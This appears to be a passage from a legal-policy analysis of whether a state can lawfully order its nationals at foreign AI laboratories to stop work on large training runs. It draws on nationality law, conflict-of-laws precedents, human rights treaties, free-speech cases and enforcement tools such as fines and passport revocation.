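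Some states still restrict renunciation. Singapore's constitution lets the government withhold registration of a renunciation made while the country is at war, or by someone who still owes military service. The person remains a citizen until the government registers the declaration. American law is more permissive, and Congress declared in 1868 that giving up one's nationality is a natural and inherent right. Citizens can renounce inside the United States only in wartime, and the Attorney General can block them, but the statute contains no such veto over an oath sworn at a consulate abroad. The government could still delay renunciations abroad, as it did when many consulates stopped offering appointments for them during the Covid-19 pandemic.

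Deen-Racsmány concludes that international law does not prohibit a state from refusing to let a citizen renounce nationality, and that the nationality remains valid for criminal law, with a possible exception for people who fear persecution. Under Article 6 of the Hague Convention, a state may not refuse to release dual nationals who acquired both nationalities involuntarily and live abroad, once they meet the conditions in its law, but the state writes those conditions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives states less room to refuse, since it provides that nobody shall be arbitrarily denied the right to change nationality.

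Singapore's rule also deals with war and conscription, where the state already has a recognised claim on the citizen's service. A state that froze renunciations because of a training run would be creating a new duty while preventing citizens from renouncing to escape it. A three-month delay might be defensible if a statute provided for it before the emergency and citizens could challenge it in court, and it could cover much of a training run. An indefinite refusal would be much harder to justify, because the ability to renounce gives citizens at least some choice about the laws that follow them abroad. Without it, an engineer's position would be closer to that of the lifelong subjects whom the British navy claimed.

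## Orders to stop, resign or return, and the host state's objections

Citizens who cannot or will not renounce their citizenship must deal with the home state's demands. Filling in a form takes little time, but obeying an order to resign can end an engineer's career and breach their contract. The host state has better grounds to resist some demands than others, depending largely on whether the engineer must do something in the host state's territory or only stop doing something.

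### Five demands

A home state could make five different demands of a citizen at a foreign laboratory:

| Demand | What the engineer does on host soil | Does host law forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report your work | Describes the job and the training run to the home state | Sometimes, if the report reveals the laboratory's secrets |
| Obtain a licence | Applies to the home state and stops covered work until it answers | Rarely, unless the application needs confidential details |
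| Stop certain tasks | Leaves those tasks to colleagues | Almost never, though refusing assigned work may breach the contract |
| Resign | Gives notice and leaves the job | Almost never, if the engineer serves the notice period |
| Come home | Leaves the country | Rarely, unless the host state has imposed an exit ban |

Reporting is the demand most likely to break host law, though it looks like the mildest. The planned size of a training run is probably a trade secret, and some countries restrict what people may tell foreign authorities. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a US court ordered a Swiss company to produce documents held in Switzerland, and the Swiss government used nondisclosure laws to stop the company from complying. A home state could avoid the problem by asking only for the employer's name and a job title, but it would learn little about the project.

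Host law seldom stands in the way of an order to come home, and the US Supreme Court upheld such an order in *Blackmer*, but it requires more than the home state needs. An engineer who leaves the laboratory for unrelated work in the same city no longer contributes to the training run. Making that person also give up a home, and perhaps a spouse's job, does nothing more to slow the project and mainly makes the engineer easier to supervise and punish.

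Requiring resignation can also go further than necessary if the laboratory has other work to offer. But resignation is easier for outsiders to check, because the home state may learn that someone has left a company but has little hope of learning which tasks an employee does there.

### When an order requires a crime

A home state might want to use its citizens inside a foreign laboratory to disable the chips, delete the model or hand over its files. These acts would be crimes in nearly every country. Under section 441 of the Restatement (Third), reproduced in a court appendix in *Petersen Energia Inversora, S.A.U. v. Argentine Republic* (2025), a state generally should not require a person to do something in another country that is illegal there. The drafters' comments apply this rule even to a state's own nationals, except in unusual circumstances.

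Section 441 also covers the reverse case, in which host law requires an act and the home state forbids it. Suppose the host state's licence names an engineer as the person who must monitor a training run for safety, and host law forbids that person to leave without a replacement. A home state order to stop work immediately would then conflict with host law. There would be no such conflict if host law only permitted or encouraged the engineer's work.

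A host government can change this by requiring conduct that it previously only permitted. In 1962 an American judge ruled against Swiss watchmakers who had agreed to hold back foreign competitors. Switzerland approved of their agreements but did not require them, so Swiss law gave them no defence. The Swiss government then issued binding export regulations, and in 1965 the court removed the parts of its judgment that conflicted with them. A host state could similarly require key staff to finish a training run, although forcing people to work would raise serious problems.

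Two of the drafters' comments help the home state. In one, they accept wider control over work that a citizen has not yet begun, because obeying is then less of a burden, so an order to turn down a job is easier to defend than an order to leave one. In the other, they allow that some conduct may be "so egregious" that a state can insist that its national stop, even if this means leaving the country. A home state would argue that risking a catastrophe is egregious, and the host state would answer that it has examined the project and disagrees.

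The rule's standing in international law is doubtful. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion* finds no general duty on states to excuse people who disobey their laws because another country's law conflicts. The Restatement (Fourth) describes a defence under US law for people who risk severe foreign penalties and have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. US courts may refuse the defence where Congress passed a statute specifically to counter foreign policies, as it did with the law against joining certain foreign boycotts. They could treat a statute against foreign AI projects the same way.

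Wallace and Griffin, in *The Restatement and Foreign Sovereign Compulsion*, argued in 1989 that the Third Restatement had neglected the better reason for the rule, which is fairness to the person caught between two governments. That reason does not depend on what states owe each other, so the doubts about international law do not weaken it. It also explains why the defence requires good faith. An engineer who had lobbied the host government for a law against leaving would have little ground to complain of being trapped by it.

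American judges sometimes order acts that foreign law forbids. In June 2025 Judge Loretta Preska gave Argentina 14 days to move its shares in the oil company YPF to an account in New York, although an Argentine statute bars any transfer without a two-thirds vote of Congress. She saw no true conflict, since Argentina could seek that vote, change the law or settle with its creditors, and she held that the American interest in enforcing judgments would prevail anyway. In March 2026 an appeals court reversed the $16 billion judgment behind the order, so the order no longer stands (Sullivan, 2026, *2nd Circ. Tosses $16B YPF Judgment Against Argentina*). Even if another judge adopted Preska's reasoning, most of it would not apply to an engineer, who cannot change the host state's law.

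### Territorial sovereignty and non-intervention

The *Lotus* ban on enforcing law in another state's territory is far more secure. The Restatement (Fourth) counts taking witness statements and serving compulsory process as enforcement, along with arrests and seizures. A consul who hands an engineer a binding order may therefore need the host state's permission, even though the *Blackmer* court saw no offence to France in a similar delivery. The home state can lower the risk of breaching the ban by publishing the order at home instead.

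Issuing an order at home does not by itself break the rule, even if the order concerns people or property abroad. But Transnational Litigation Blog's *Enforcing U.S. Judgments Against “Foreign” Assets of Foreign Sovereigns* argues that Preska's order conflicted with the ban on seizing property in other countries, though it acknowledges that people may question whether such an order counts as enforcement. Ryngaert finds similar uncertainty about orders to produce data stored on foreign servers. These doubts matter much less for a demand to stop work than for a demand to hand over files, because stopping work moves nothing across a border.

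The well-established principle of non-intervention protects a state's freedom to decide its own internal affairs, and Kamminga notes that laws about events abroad may conflict with it. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that wrongful intervention involves coercion, but a stop order pressures an engineer rather than the host government. The host state would have a stronger argument for coercion if the home state withdrew many engineers at once and offered to let them return if the host state banned large training runs. Even then, the host state would find few precedents. Ryngaert reports that governments now rarely invoke the principle explicitly to limit one another's jurisdiction.

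### Weighing the two states' interests

The US Restatements have twice changed their position on balancing competing interests. Under the Second Restatement, states with conflicting rules had to consider, in good faith, limiting enforcement in light of each state's vital interests, the hardship to the person and where the conduct would take place. The Third turned this balancing into a reasonableness test, which the Fourth no longer treats as a rule of international law.

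The Third Restatement's factors give a mixed result for a stop order. The engineer's nationality favours the home state, and the location of the work favours the host state. An engineer who signed a contract before the order has a justified expectation of keeping the job. The home state's case is stronger if many other states regulate the same activity than if it acts alone.

Under the comments on these factors, a legislature's decision may be reasonable where the same decision by an official under a general mandate is not, so a specific statute on AI work is safer than a letter based on old export rules. Criminal penalties are also harder to justify than civil ones. A host state's strong policy of encouraging the work is not decisive, because both states may have reasonable claims. A state has to defer only if people cannot obey both states' rules and the other state's interest is clearly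 greater.

Judges have never agreed on how to apply a reasonableness test. Some American courts weighed the foreign state's interests against those of the United States, while others thought judges were not competent to do so. States also seldom rely on reasonableness today, so a host government would probably find the test's factors more useful in a diplomatic protest than in court.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

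A 1982 dispute over a gas pipeline tested several of these arguments. President Reagan had banned American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet pipeline to western Europe because Poland's communist government had imposed martial law. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982). The new rules also covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

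The rules applied to any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". This meant US citizens and residents wherever they were, anyone inside the country, American companies, and any company anywhere that any of them owned or controlled. The European Community, the predecessor of the European Union, sent Washington a formal legal reply that August.

The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) accept nationality and territory as the two generally recognised grounds for jurisdiction. The nationality ground lets a state make rules "for nationals, wherever they are", and the *Comments* accept that this will sometimes overlap with another state's power over its territory. They quote the American definition in full, including the words about citizens abroad, but object only to its treatment of companies.

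The Community therefore implied that Washington could bind an American working in Europe. This is useful evidence for a home state because it comes from host governments in the middle of an angry dispute. But it is weak evidence, because the Community was defending its companies and had little reason to discuss individual Americans, and the rules concerned exports, not jobs.

The Community conceded nothing on companies. It argued that a company takes its nationality from where it is incorporated and has its registered office, relying on the International Court of Justice's 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction*. In its view, an American parent or shareholder did not make a French company American, and neither did American parts or patents, because goods and technology have no nationality. By this reasoning, a home state could order its citizen to leave a foreign laboratory but could not order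 the laboratory to stop, even if the home state's investors owned it and it ran on the home state's chips.

The Community also objected that the ban disrupted, without compensation, contracts that had been free of American restrictions when the parties signed them. It pointed out that the United States had let companies honour existing contracts under its embargoes during the Iranian hostage crisis and on grain for the Soviet Union. An engineer whose employment contract predates an order to stop work could make the same complaint.

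Reagan lifted the controls in November 1982. Kamminga attributes the retreat to diplomatic protests and blocking statutes, which forbid people to comply with foreign measures. But the United States did not give up the underlying claim. Ryngaert notes that its sanctions rules still cover some foreign companies under American control, despite further protests. Allies can thus force a government to withdraw a measure without settling whether it was lawful.

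### Five days to resign

Suppose an engineer earns $240,000 a year at a foreign laboratory under a contract with a three-month notice period and a $120,000 retention bonus if the engineer is still employed on 30 June 2027. On Monday 1 March, the home state orders the engineer to resign and leave by Saturday 6 March.

If the engineer gives notice on 1 March, the contract runs until 1 June. Leaving on 6 March, 87 days early, would breach the contract and cost the engineer about $57,000 in salary as well as the bonus. The laboratory could also sue. Employment law varies, but courts seldom force anyone to keep working, and an employer can usually claim no more than the loss it can prove. If the laboratory hires a contractor for those 87 days at $15,000 a month more than the engineer's salary, it loses about $43,000. It might claim far more for a delayed training run, but it would struggle to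 prove that one person's departure caused the delay.

The engineer would want to tell the host state's court that a government had ordered the departure, but that defence may fail. In 1965 the US government ordered the French subsidiary of Fruehauf, an American company, to cancel a contract to supply truck trailers to China, and a French court ordered the subsidiary to go ahead. Section 441 uses the case to explain that if the subsidiary had obeyed Washington and its customer had sued, the French court need not have excused the breach. An unreasonable order does not ordinarily provide a defence abroad, on the section's reasoning, and a host court might well consider five days unreasonable.

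The contract would not excuse staying, either. In 1968 a US appeals court ruled against a bank that had refused to produce documents from its German branch, partly because its customers might sue. The court held that the risk of civil liability was not enough to excuse the bank. An engineer who stayed until 1 June could expect a similar ruling from an American court. Each country's courts could reject the other's law as an excuse, so the engineer would face legal consequences whether they stayed or left.

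The home state can prevent most of this by setting separate dates for stopping the work and leaving the job. If the engineer stops covered tasks by 6 March but stays employed until 1 June, nobody has to break the notice period. The engineer would still lose the bonus, which falls due on 30 June. If the state let the engineer stay in the job and do other work, the engineer would keep the bonus too. A laboratory with no other work to offer could put the engineer on paid leave, though it may not want to pay someone who isn't working.

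A full wind-down, in which the engineer does the old job until the notice expires, would suit the laboratory much better than the home state. Letting traders deliver grain they had already sold somewhat weakened the 1980 embargo, but 87 days is long enough for the Singapore laboratory in the earlier example to complete its whole training run. The home state should therefore give the engineer time to leave the job but very little time to finish the work.

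It should also say what happens when host law gets in the way. Wallace and Griffin quote a 1953 American judgment against makers of electric lamps that offers a model. Under it, a Dutch company was not in contempt for doing anything abroad that local law required, or for not doing anything that local law forbade. A stop order built on these lines might read:

> You must stop designing, operating or improving the training run by 6 March. You may remain employed on other work. If your employer has no other work for you, you must give notice by 13 March and may stay on leave until the notice period ends. This order does not require you to break the law of the country where you work.

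The last sentence protects the engineer, but it also lets the host state easily defeat the order by making the work compulsory. A home state could accept that risk, since few governments would want to conscript foreign engineers. The home state could also offer to replace lost bonuses. Paying this engineer $120,000 would probably cost less than a prosecution and would answer the Community's complaint about compensation.

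### The host state's case and the home state's reply

Suppose the laboratory has 200 engineers, 40 of them nationals of the home state, and all 40 receive the order at the same time. The host government has licensed the laboratory, reviewed its safeguards and given these people visas for this work. The home state has taken a fifth of the engineers from a lawful business without asking the host state. It is using its citizens to stop a project that the host state has chosen to allow, and it has little interest in how they earn a living.

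European politicians objected strongly to a similar measure, the extended pipeline ban, in 1982. A working document of the European Parliament called it an "intolerable interference" in the independence of the member states, and the Community protested that its companies were being "pressed into service" for American trade policy. A host government could make the same complaint about its laboratory's engineers. It could add that the home state would never tolerate such treatment itself, which is the test the Third Restatement's notes suggest. Washington, for example, would almost certainly protest if Beijing ordered every Chinese citizen to leave California's AI laboratories.

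The home state's best reply is that a host state may license a laboratory but has no right to the labour of another country's citizens. The laboratory keeps its chips, its premises and 160 engineers, and it can recruit more. The order does not apply to the laboratory or the host government. If a rival company had hired the same 40 people by offering better salaries, the project would have been set back just as much, and nobody would have called it a breach of sovereignty. The Community's 1982 complaint concerned companies that the Community's own test classed as European, whereas these engineers are foreigners in the host state.

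This reply is convincing if the order covers only people who hold no nationality but the home state's and requires them only to stop work. Losing staff harms the host state, but international law does not generally protect a government from every harm that another state's lawful rules cause. The reply is much weaker if ten of the 40 are also citizens of the host state, and it fails if the order requires anyone to damage the laboratory's systems or take its files.

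A home state can defend its order consistently only if it would accept the same order from Beijing to Chinese citizens working in California. Otherwise it is claiming a privilege for itself, and other governments will have little reason to respect that claim.

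## What rights the engineer has against the home state

The engineer may have a ground for complaint even if the host state does not. Human rights treaties and national constitutions protect people against their own government, and a stop order affects several of the rights they list.

The treaty rights an engineer can use against the home state depend on the engineer's nationality. The two main UN human rights treaties, both from 1966, are the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which includes the right to leave a country, and the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which includes the right to work. The United States ratified the first but only signed the second, which 173 countries have ratified, according to Unratified's *The Covenant*. China ratified the second but only signed the first. An American engineer therefore can't rely on the treaty right to work against the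 US government, and a Chinese engineer can't rely on the treaty right to leave against the Chinese government.

### Do these rights protect a citizen abroad?

Most human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction". In section 410 the word means the power to make law, but in a human rights treaty it usually means control over a place or a person. A government could therefore claim jurisdiction to order an engineer abroad to stop work, then answer the engineer's human rights complaint by arguing that the engineer is outside its jurisdiction.

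The European Court of Human Rights gave governments some support for this in *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022, available on BAILII). Kurdish-led forces were holding two French women and their children in camps in Syria, and the women's parents wanted France to bring them home. The court held that nationality "cannot constitute an autonomous basis of jurisdiction", and that a French government decision does not bring people abroad under French jurisdiction merely by affecting them. It made an exception for the right to enter one's own country, since that right would be useless if it protected only people already there. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child had taken a broader view of the same issue, according to Lawfare.

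But France had refused to help its citizens, whereas a stop order commands them and threatens a penalty. The judges also accepted that consular officials can bring a person under their state's jurisdiction by exerting authority and control abroad. If the home state seizes the engineer's house or puts the engineer on trial, it acts on its own territory, where the treaty plainly applies. An engineer who obeys at once never faces a penalty, and so may have the most trouble getting a hearing in Strasbourg.

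The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has been more generous. In *Sophie Vidal Martins v. Uruguay* (1982), a Uruguayan journalist in Mexico complained that her government would not give her a new passport. The Committee reasoned that issuing passports to Uruguayans was clearly a matter for Uruguay wherever they lived, so Uruguay had to respect her right to leave any country even though she was already outside Uruguay. An engineer abroad could similarly argue that the home state must respect their Covenant rights when it gives an order that only it can give.

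The United States has long argued that this Covenant protects only people who are both on a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. An American engineer would do better to rely on the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the Bill of Rights still binds the government when it acts against a citizen abroad.

### Work

Article 6 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises the right to earn a living by "work which he freely chooses or accepts". The engineer chose this job, and the order takes it away. *General Comment No. 18* (2006), an official interpretation of the article by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adds a right not to lose employment unfairly. A state that deliberately cuts back the right to work must prove that it considered all the alternatives first.

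The home state can reply that, as the Committee accepts, Article 6 does not give anyone an absolute right to a job. Article 4 of the same Covenant allows limits set by law to promote the general welfare, and every state bars some people from some kinds of work.

Whether a ban violates the engineer's rights depends heavily on how much other work it leaves open. Lithuania once barred former KGB officers for ten years from many private-sector jobs, including in banking, communications and education. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found this discriminatory and disproportionate. A law that barred citizens from all AI work abroad would have a similar defect, because it would close most of a profession to them. Under the much narrower model clause, an engineer who leaves a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations could still train smaller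 models, test large ones for dangerous abilities or teach.

The hardest case is a specialist whose main skill is keeping tens of thousands of chips working together. Few employers outside the largest laboratories need that skill, and those that do, such as weather services, usually pay far less. But Article 6 protects the opportunity to earn a living, not a particular salary. A narrow ban would probably survive a challenge under it, especially if the state compensated the specialist for some of the lost income.

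### Movement

Article 12 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. Under the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), a state may not make that freedom depend on why people travel or how long they stay away.

An order to stop work barely restricts the engineer's right under Article 12, since the engineer can remain in Singapore for as long as Singapore allows. The job may have been the whole reason for the move, but losing it affects the engineer's work, and Article 12 does not protect everything a person does while abroad.

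An order to come home is much harder to defend than an order to stop working, because it ends the engineer's stay abroad. Article 12(3) of the ICCPR allows restrictions that the law provides for and that are necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee also requires states to use the least intrusive measure that would work. Once the engineer has stopped the work, bringing them home does little more to protect those interests.

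The home state might argue that the engineer could keep helping the laboratory in secret, but it would need evidence about that particular engineer. The Committee gives the example that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold "State secrets", and knowing how to train a large model is a weaker reason to stop someone.

Uruguay's ambassador offered Vidal Martins a document that would have let her travel home but not leave again. She refused it, and the Committee found that Uruguay had violated Article 12 of the Covenant. A home state that recalled its engineers and then banned them from leaving would put them in the position she refused to accept. *Blackmer* offers little support for such a ban, because the Supreme Court decided it 34 years before the Covenant existed, and the subpoenas required a witness to attend a trial, with his travel paid, not to move back permanently.

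Article 12 also limits how a state can punish disobedience. Article 12(4) forbids a state to deprive anyone arbitrarily of the right to enter their own country, and the Committee sees few circumstances, if any, in which doing so could be reasonable. A state therefore cannot use exile as a punishment, and an engineer who is refused a passport renewal could bring the same complaint that Vidal Martins won. The Committee reads "his own country" as broader than the country of nationality, so Article 12(4) may also protect some long-term residents. The United States might therefore breach it by cancelling the permit of an Indian engineer who had lived there for twenty years.

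### Bernstein and the encryption rules

Engineers write code and give advice, and both can be speech. The best-known American case on code began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, which he had described in an academic paper and two short programs. He sued after the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" it, a term that would have covered posting it on the internet.

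In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges ruled for Bernstein. The government argued that code differs from other writing because it can control a machine. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They concluded that its practical function did not remove its free-speech protection under the First Amendment. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version.

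The licensing system failed for two reasons. First, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the judges considered almost no limit. Second, the procedure was inadequate. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

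The ruling has less authority than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption code before the rehearing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. But the Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects source code. The Second Circuit agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but allowed the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

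### Holder and advice to foreign groups

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a better precedent for the home state. Congress had made it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the Secretary of State designates as terrorist organisations. The law covers US citizens abroad. An American charity wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, even though the charity planned to help the group only through speech.

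The majority deferred to the government's judgement that even harmless help frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look respectable. But the law leaves people free to speak independently. Little explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Brief* that the law bans a service only if the person providing it acts under the group's direction or in coordination with the group.

Suppose an American in Singapore finds a cheaper way to train large models and posts it online. This is independent speech to the whole world, and a rule requiring a licence before posting would face the objections that succeeded in *Bernstein*. The government could invoke the exception for publications that threaten national security, but the *Bernstein* judges quoted a standard of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A training method that takes a laboratory months to use would rarely meet it.

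If the engineer gives the same method privately to an employer and spends the next three months making it work on the employer's chips, the engineer is providing a service under the employer's direction. Most of this work is conduct, such as starting jobs and replacing failed machines, and a law against operating large training runs would restrict it whether or not the engineer expressed an idea. Courts usually uphold such laws if they serve an important purpose unrelated to speech and burden speech no more than necessary.

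Private advice is the difficult part. An engineer who only answers a laboratory's technical questions is speaking, and *Holder* allowed Congress to ban such speech on special facts. Congress had found the designated groups "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps that conduct (quoted in Faegre Drinker 2010). Nobody has made such a finding about a licensed laboratory in Singapore. The argument that help frees up a group's resources is also too broad for AI, since it would cover the safety tester and the payroll clerk whom the model clause exempts. Courts would probably uphold a ban on advice to a rival's military laboratory. To ban advice to a civilian laboratory in a friendly country, the government would need strong evidence of danger, and the result is hard to predict.

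### Fair notice and work already begun

Article 15 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from convicting anyone of a crime for something that was not a crime when they did it. A state may not suspend this rule even in an emergency, and the US Constitution has its own ban on retroactive criminal laws. But a law passed in 2027 that punished only work done after it took effect would not be retroactive, even for an engineer who signed a contract in 2025.

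Counting earlier training complicates this. Suppose a laboratory uses 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before the law takes effect and another 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> afterwards, which takes the run past the limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. An engineer who knowingly works on the second stage breaks the law by what they do after it takes effect, but one who left after the first stage has done nothing punishable, even though their work helped the run cross the limit.

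A criminal law must also be clear enough for people to follow. Senator Hawley's bill defines AI so broadly that engineers would have to guess which of the covered programs officials cared about. Words such as "frontier" or "dangerous" would be worse. A compute threshold is precise, but "improve" in the model clause is less so, because it is unclear whether it covers a volunteer who fixes a free software library and suspects that the laboratory uses it. Little reports that the Court in *Holder* would not consider such hypothetical cases because the charity's own plans clearly fell within the law. The volunteer might have a good vagueness defence, but the engineer who runs the chips would not.

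A well-written personal notice solves much of this problem. It should name the project and the forbidden tasks, give the legal basis and the reasons, and state when the order starts and ends. It should also explain the penalties and how to apply for a licence or challenge the order in court.

Review has to be fast. Even the 90-day limit in *Bernstein* would be too long for the Singapore engineer, whose training run lasts about 87 days. A decision on day 90, whether a licence or a refusal, would come after the run had finished.

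### Forced labour

A stop order is not forced labour, because it exacts no work from the engineer. The International Labour Organization defines forced labour as work or service that someone exacts under threat of a penalty from a person who has not volunteered for it, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopts this definition. The definition is too narrow to support an engineer's objection that a government controls people's labour when it decides where they may not work.

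A forced-labour claim would succeed if the home state ordered its engineers back and made them work in a government laboratory. The state may make a generous offer of a job at home as long as the engineer can refuse it. If engineers who refuse are prosecuted under the stop order, while those who accept have the charges dropped, the offer begins to look like compulsion. An order to stay at the foreign laboratory and sabotage the training run would also compel the engineer to perform a service, and it would break host law.

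The International Labour Organization's 1930 Forced Labour Convention excludes compulsory military service from its definition of forced labour, along with work in emergencies that endanger the population, such as floods and epidemics. A government that expected an AI catastrophe might invoke the emergency exception to draft engineers into defensive work, but the exception fits a sudden disaster under way much better than a risk that experts dispute.

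### Equal treatment and the China Initiative

A U.S. stop order applies to an American engineer but not to a German on the same team. That difference is defensible, because the United States generally has no authority over the German. Treating some citizens differently from others is harder to justify, and this may happen if officials looking for Americans at Chinese laboratories start by searching for Chinese names.

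The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but many cases came to involve academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese ties on official forms. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 people charged, of whom 130 had Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a US citizen, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. After a review, the department ended the programme in February 2022. It had found no racial bias in charging decisions but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment.

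The collapsed prosecutions are better evidence of bias than the share of defendants with Chinese heritage, because they suggest that prosecutors treated ordinary academic contacts as suspicious. The share alone does not prove bias, since Beijing's recruitment programmes approach many people with family ties to China.

Khawam and Schnabel propose to judge foreign staff at US laboratories by their contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone. They point to arms-export rules that let companies screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties. This is better than judging by birthplace, but an engineer born in Shanghai who visits elderly parents every year still has more contacts than one born in Ohio, and may be no more likely to defy an order. The problem affects much of the field. Khawam and Schnabel cite a count in which 38 per cent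 of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China.

A home state can avoid most of this by basing the order only on what the engineer does. If the order covers everyone who operates a run above the threshold, officials have no reason to ask about parents or travel. They could still enforce it selectively, so the government should publish how many orders it issues, broken down by the recipient's country of birth.

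### When the laboratory is in another EU country

If France ordered an engineer to leave a laboratory in Munich, the engineer could object under Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives workers the right to take jobs in other member states. Workers can use this right against their own government, but it would not cover a job in Singapore. In the *Bosman* case of 1995, about a Belgian footballer, the EU's highest court held that rules that make it harder for people to leave their home state to work in another member state can breach this right even if they apply to everyone.

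France could argue public security, which Article 45 recognises as a reason for limits. In *Jipa* (2008), which concerned a Romanian whose government wanted to stop him travelling to Belgium, the court required a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat arising from the person's own conduct. France would struggle to show this if it allowed similar training runs in Paris. Even if it banned them, it would have to explain why German supervision was inadequate.

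The EU's AI Act creates a further difficulty, because its preamble says that member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. The Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk, but it does not ban them. France could argue that national security remains its own responsibility, but it would have a much safer legal basis if the EU adopted the limit for all its members.

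### The terms of a defensible order

A home state could write an order that meets most of these objections. The periods suggested below fit a training run of about three months.

| Feature | Possible term | Main objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Covers designing, operating or improving the run, but not publishing, safety testing or clerical work | Work and speech |
| Clear threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with an official answer within seven days for anyone unsure | Vagueness |
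| Time limit | Ends after six months unless the government renews it with fresh reasons | Proportionality |
| Licences | Published criteria and a decision within 14 days | Unlimited official discretion |
| Review | A court hearing within 30 days, at which the government must prove its case | Arbitrary orders |
| Compensation | Up to six months' lost pay, plus any lost bonus | Unfair loss of employment |

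Court review of the order will cause the government the most trouble, because the government may know a training run's size only from spies or an informant inside the laboratory and will not want to reveal either in court. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers who can see secret evidence on a person's behalf but generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. This restriction makes the hearing imperfect, but it is still far better than no hearing.

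Compensation would cost the state relatively little. For the 40 engineers in the earlier example, each earning $240,000 a year, six months' pay would cost $4.8 million. Also replacing a $120,000 bonus for each of them would bring the total to $9.6 million. A government that believes a training run could cause a catastrophe can afford this, and if it refuses to pay, a court may question how serious it thinks the danger is.

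## What happens if an engineer refuses, and how much a foreign project would lose

Compensation and a fair hearing will persuade some engineers to stop, but others will carry on working. The home state cannot send police to a foreign laboratory, so it has to use whatever the engineer still owns, needs or wants at home. This gives it strong leverage over someone who has a house there and elderly parents to visit, but very little over someone who has settled abroad for good.

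### Money and property at home

A fine is the simplest penalty. The home state can collect it from property on its own territory, as the United States did with Blackmer's fine. It can sell the engineer's house or take money from a bank account, and a court can freeze the account during the case. The court has to act quickly, because an engineer who hears that a ban is coming can move savings abroad in minutes.

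The size of the fine matters less than how much property the home state can seize. If an engineer who earns $240,000 a year keeps $60,000 in the home state and everything else in the host state, the home state can collect only $60,000 of a $1 million fine, so the engineer loses three months' pay and keeps the job.

Courts in the host country would rarely help collect the rest, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penal laws. Foreign banks' reports to the US tax authorities could show the US government where the money is, but they give it no power to seize the money.

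The United States Treasury could also put sanctions on the laboratory. American banks, which handle many of the world's dollar payments, would then have to block the laboratory's dollar payments, including wages. That would affect every engineer on the team, whatever their nationality, until the laboratory switched to paying in local currency.

### Revoking a passport

Philip Agee worked for the CIA from 1957 to 1968. In 1974 he announced a campaign to expose its officers and drive them out of the countries where they operated, and over the next few years he identified hundreds of people as CIA personnel. In December 1979 the Secretary of State revoked his passport and sent a notice to him in West Germany, where he lived, giving the reasons and offering him a hearing there at five days' notice. Agee sued instead.

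Agee, who faced no criminal charges, won in the lower courts but lost 7–2 in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Haig v. Agee*, 1981). A State Department regulation allowed the government to revoke a citizen's passport if their activities abroad were causing or likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. The Passport Act of 1926 did not mention revocation, but the majority inferred that Congress had approved of it because administrations had long claimed the power openly, even though they had hardly ever used it. The majority also held that the government could revoke a passport first and hold a hearing promptly afterwards.

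A government could use the same power against an engineer within days, without a trial. But the judgment has limits that would matter in an AI case. Agee conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that his activities were causing or likely to cause serious damage, so the judges never tested the government's evidence. An engineer on a licensed project in Singapore would contest this, and the government would have to explain how one person's work on a civilian model seriously damages the United States. Agee had also promised in his CIA contract to publish nothing about the agency without its permission, but most AI engineers have made no promises to the government.

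The majority treated the revocation as a limit on Agee's actions, not his speech. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, some critics think this confused the two. Their criticism would help an engineer who only advises a laboratory more than one who operates its chips.

Losing a passport does not end citizenship, and the US government gave Agee papers that let him return directly to the United States. Uruguay offered a similar one-way document in the Vidal Martins case, but the UN Human Rights Committee still found that it had violated the Covenant. The United States, however, reads the Covenant more narrowly.

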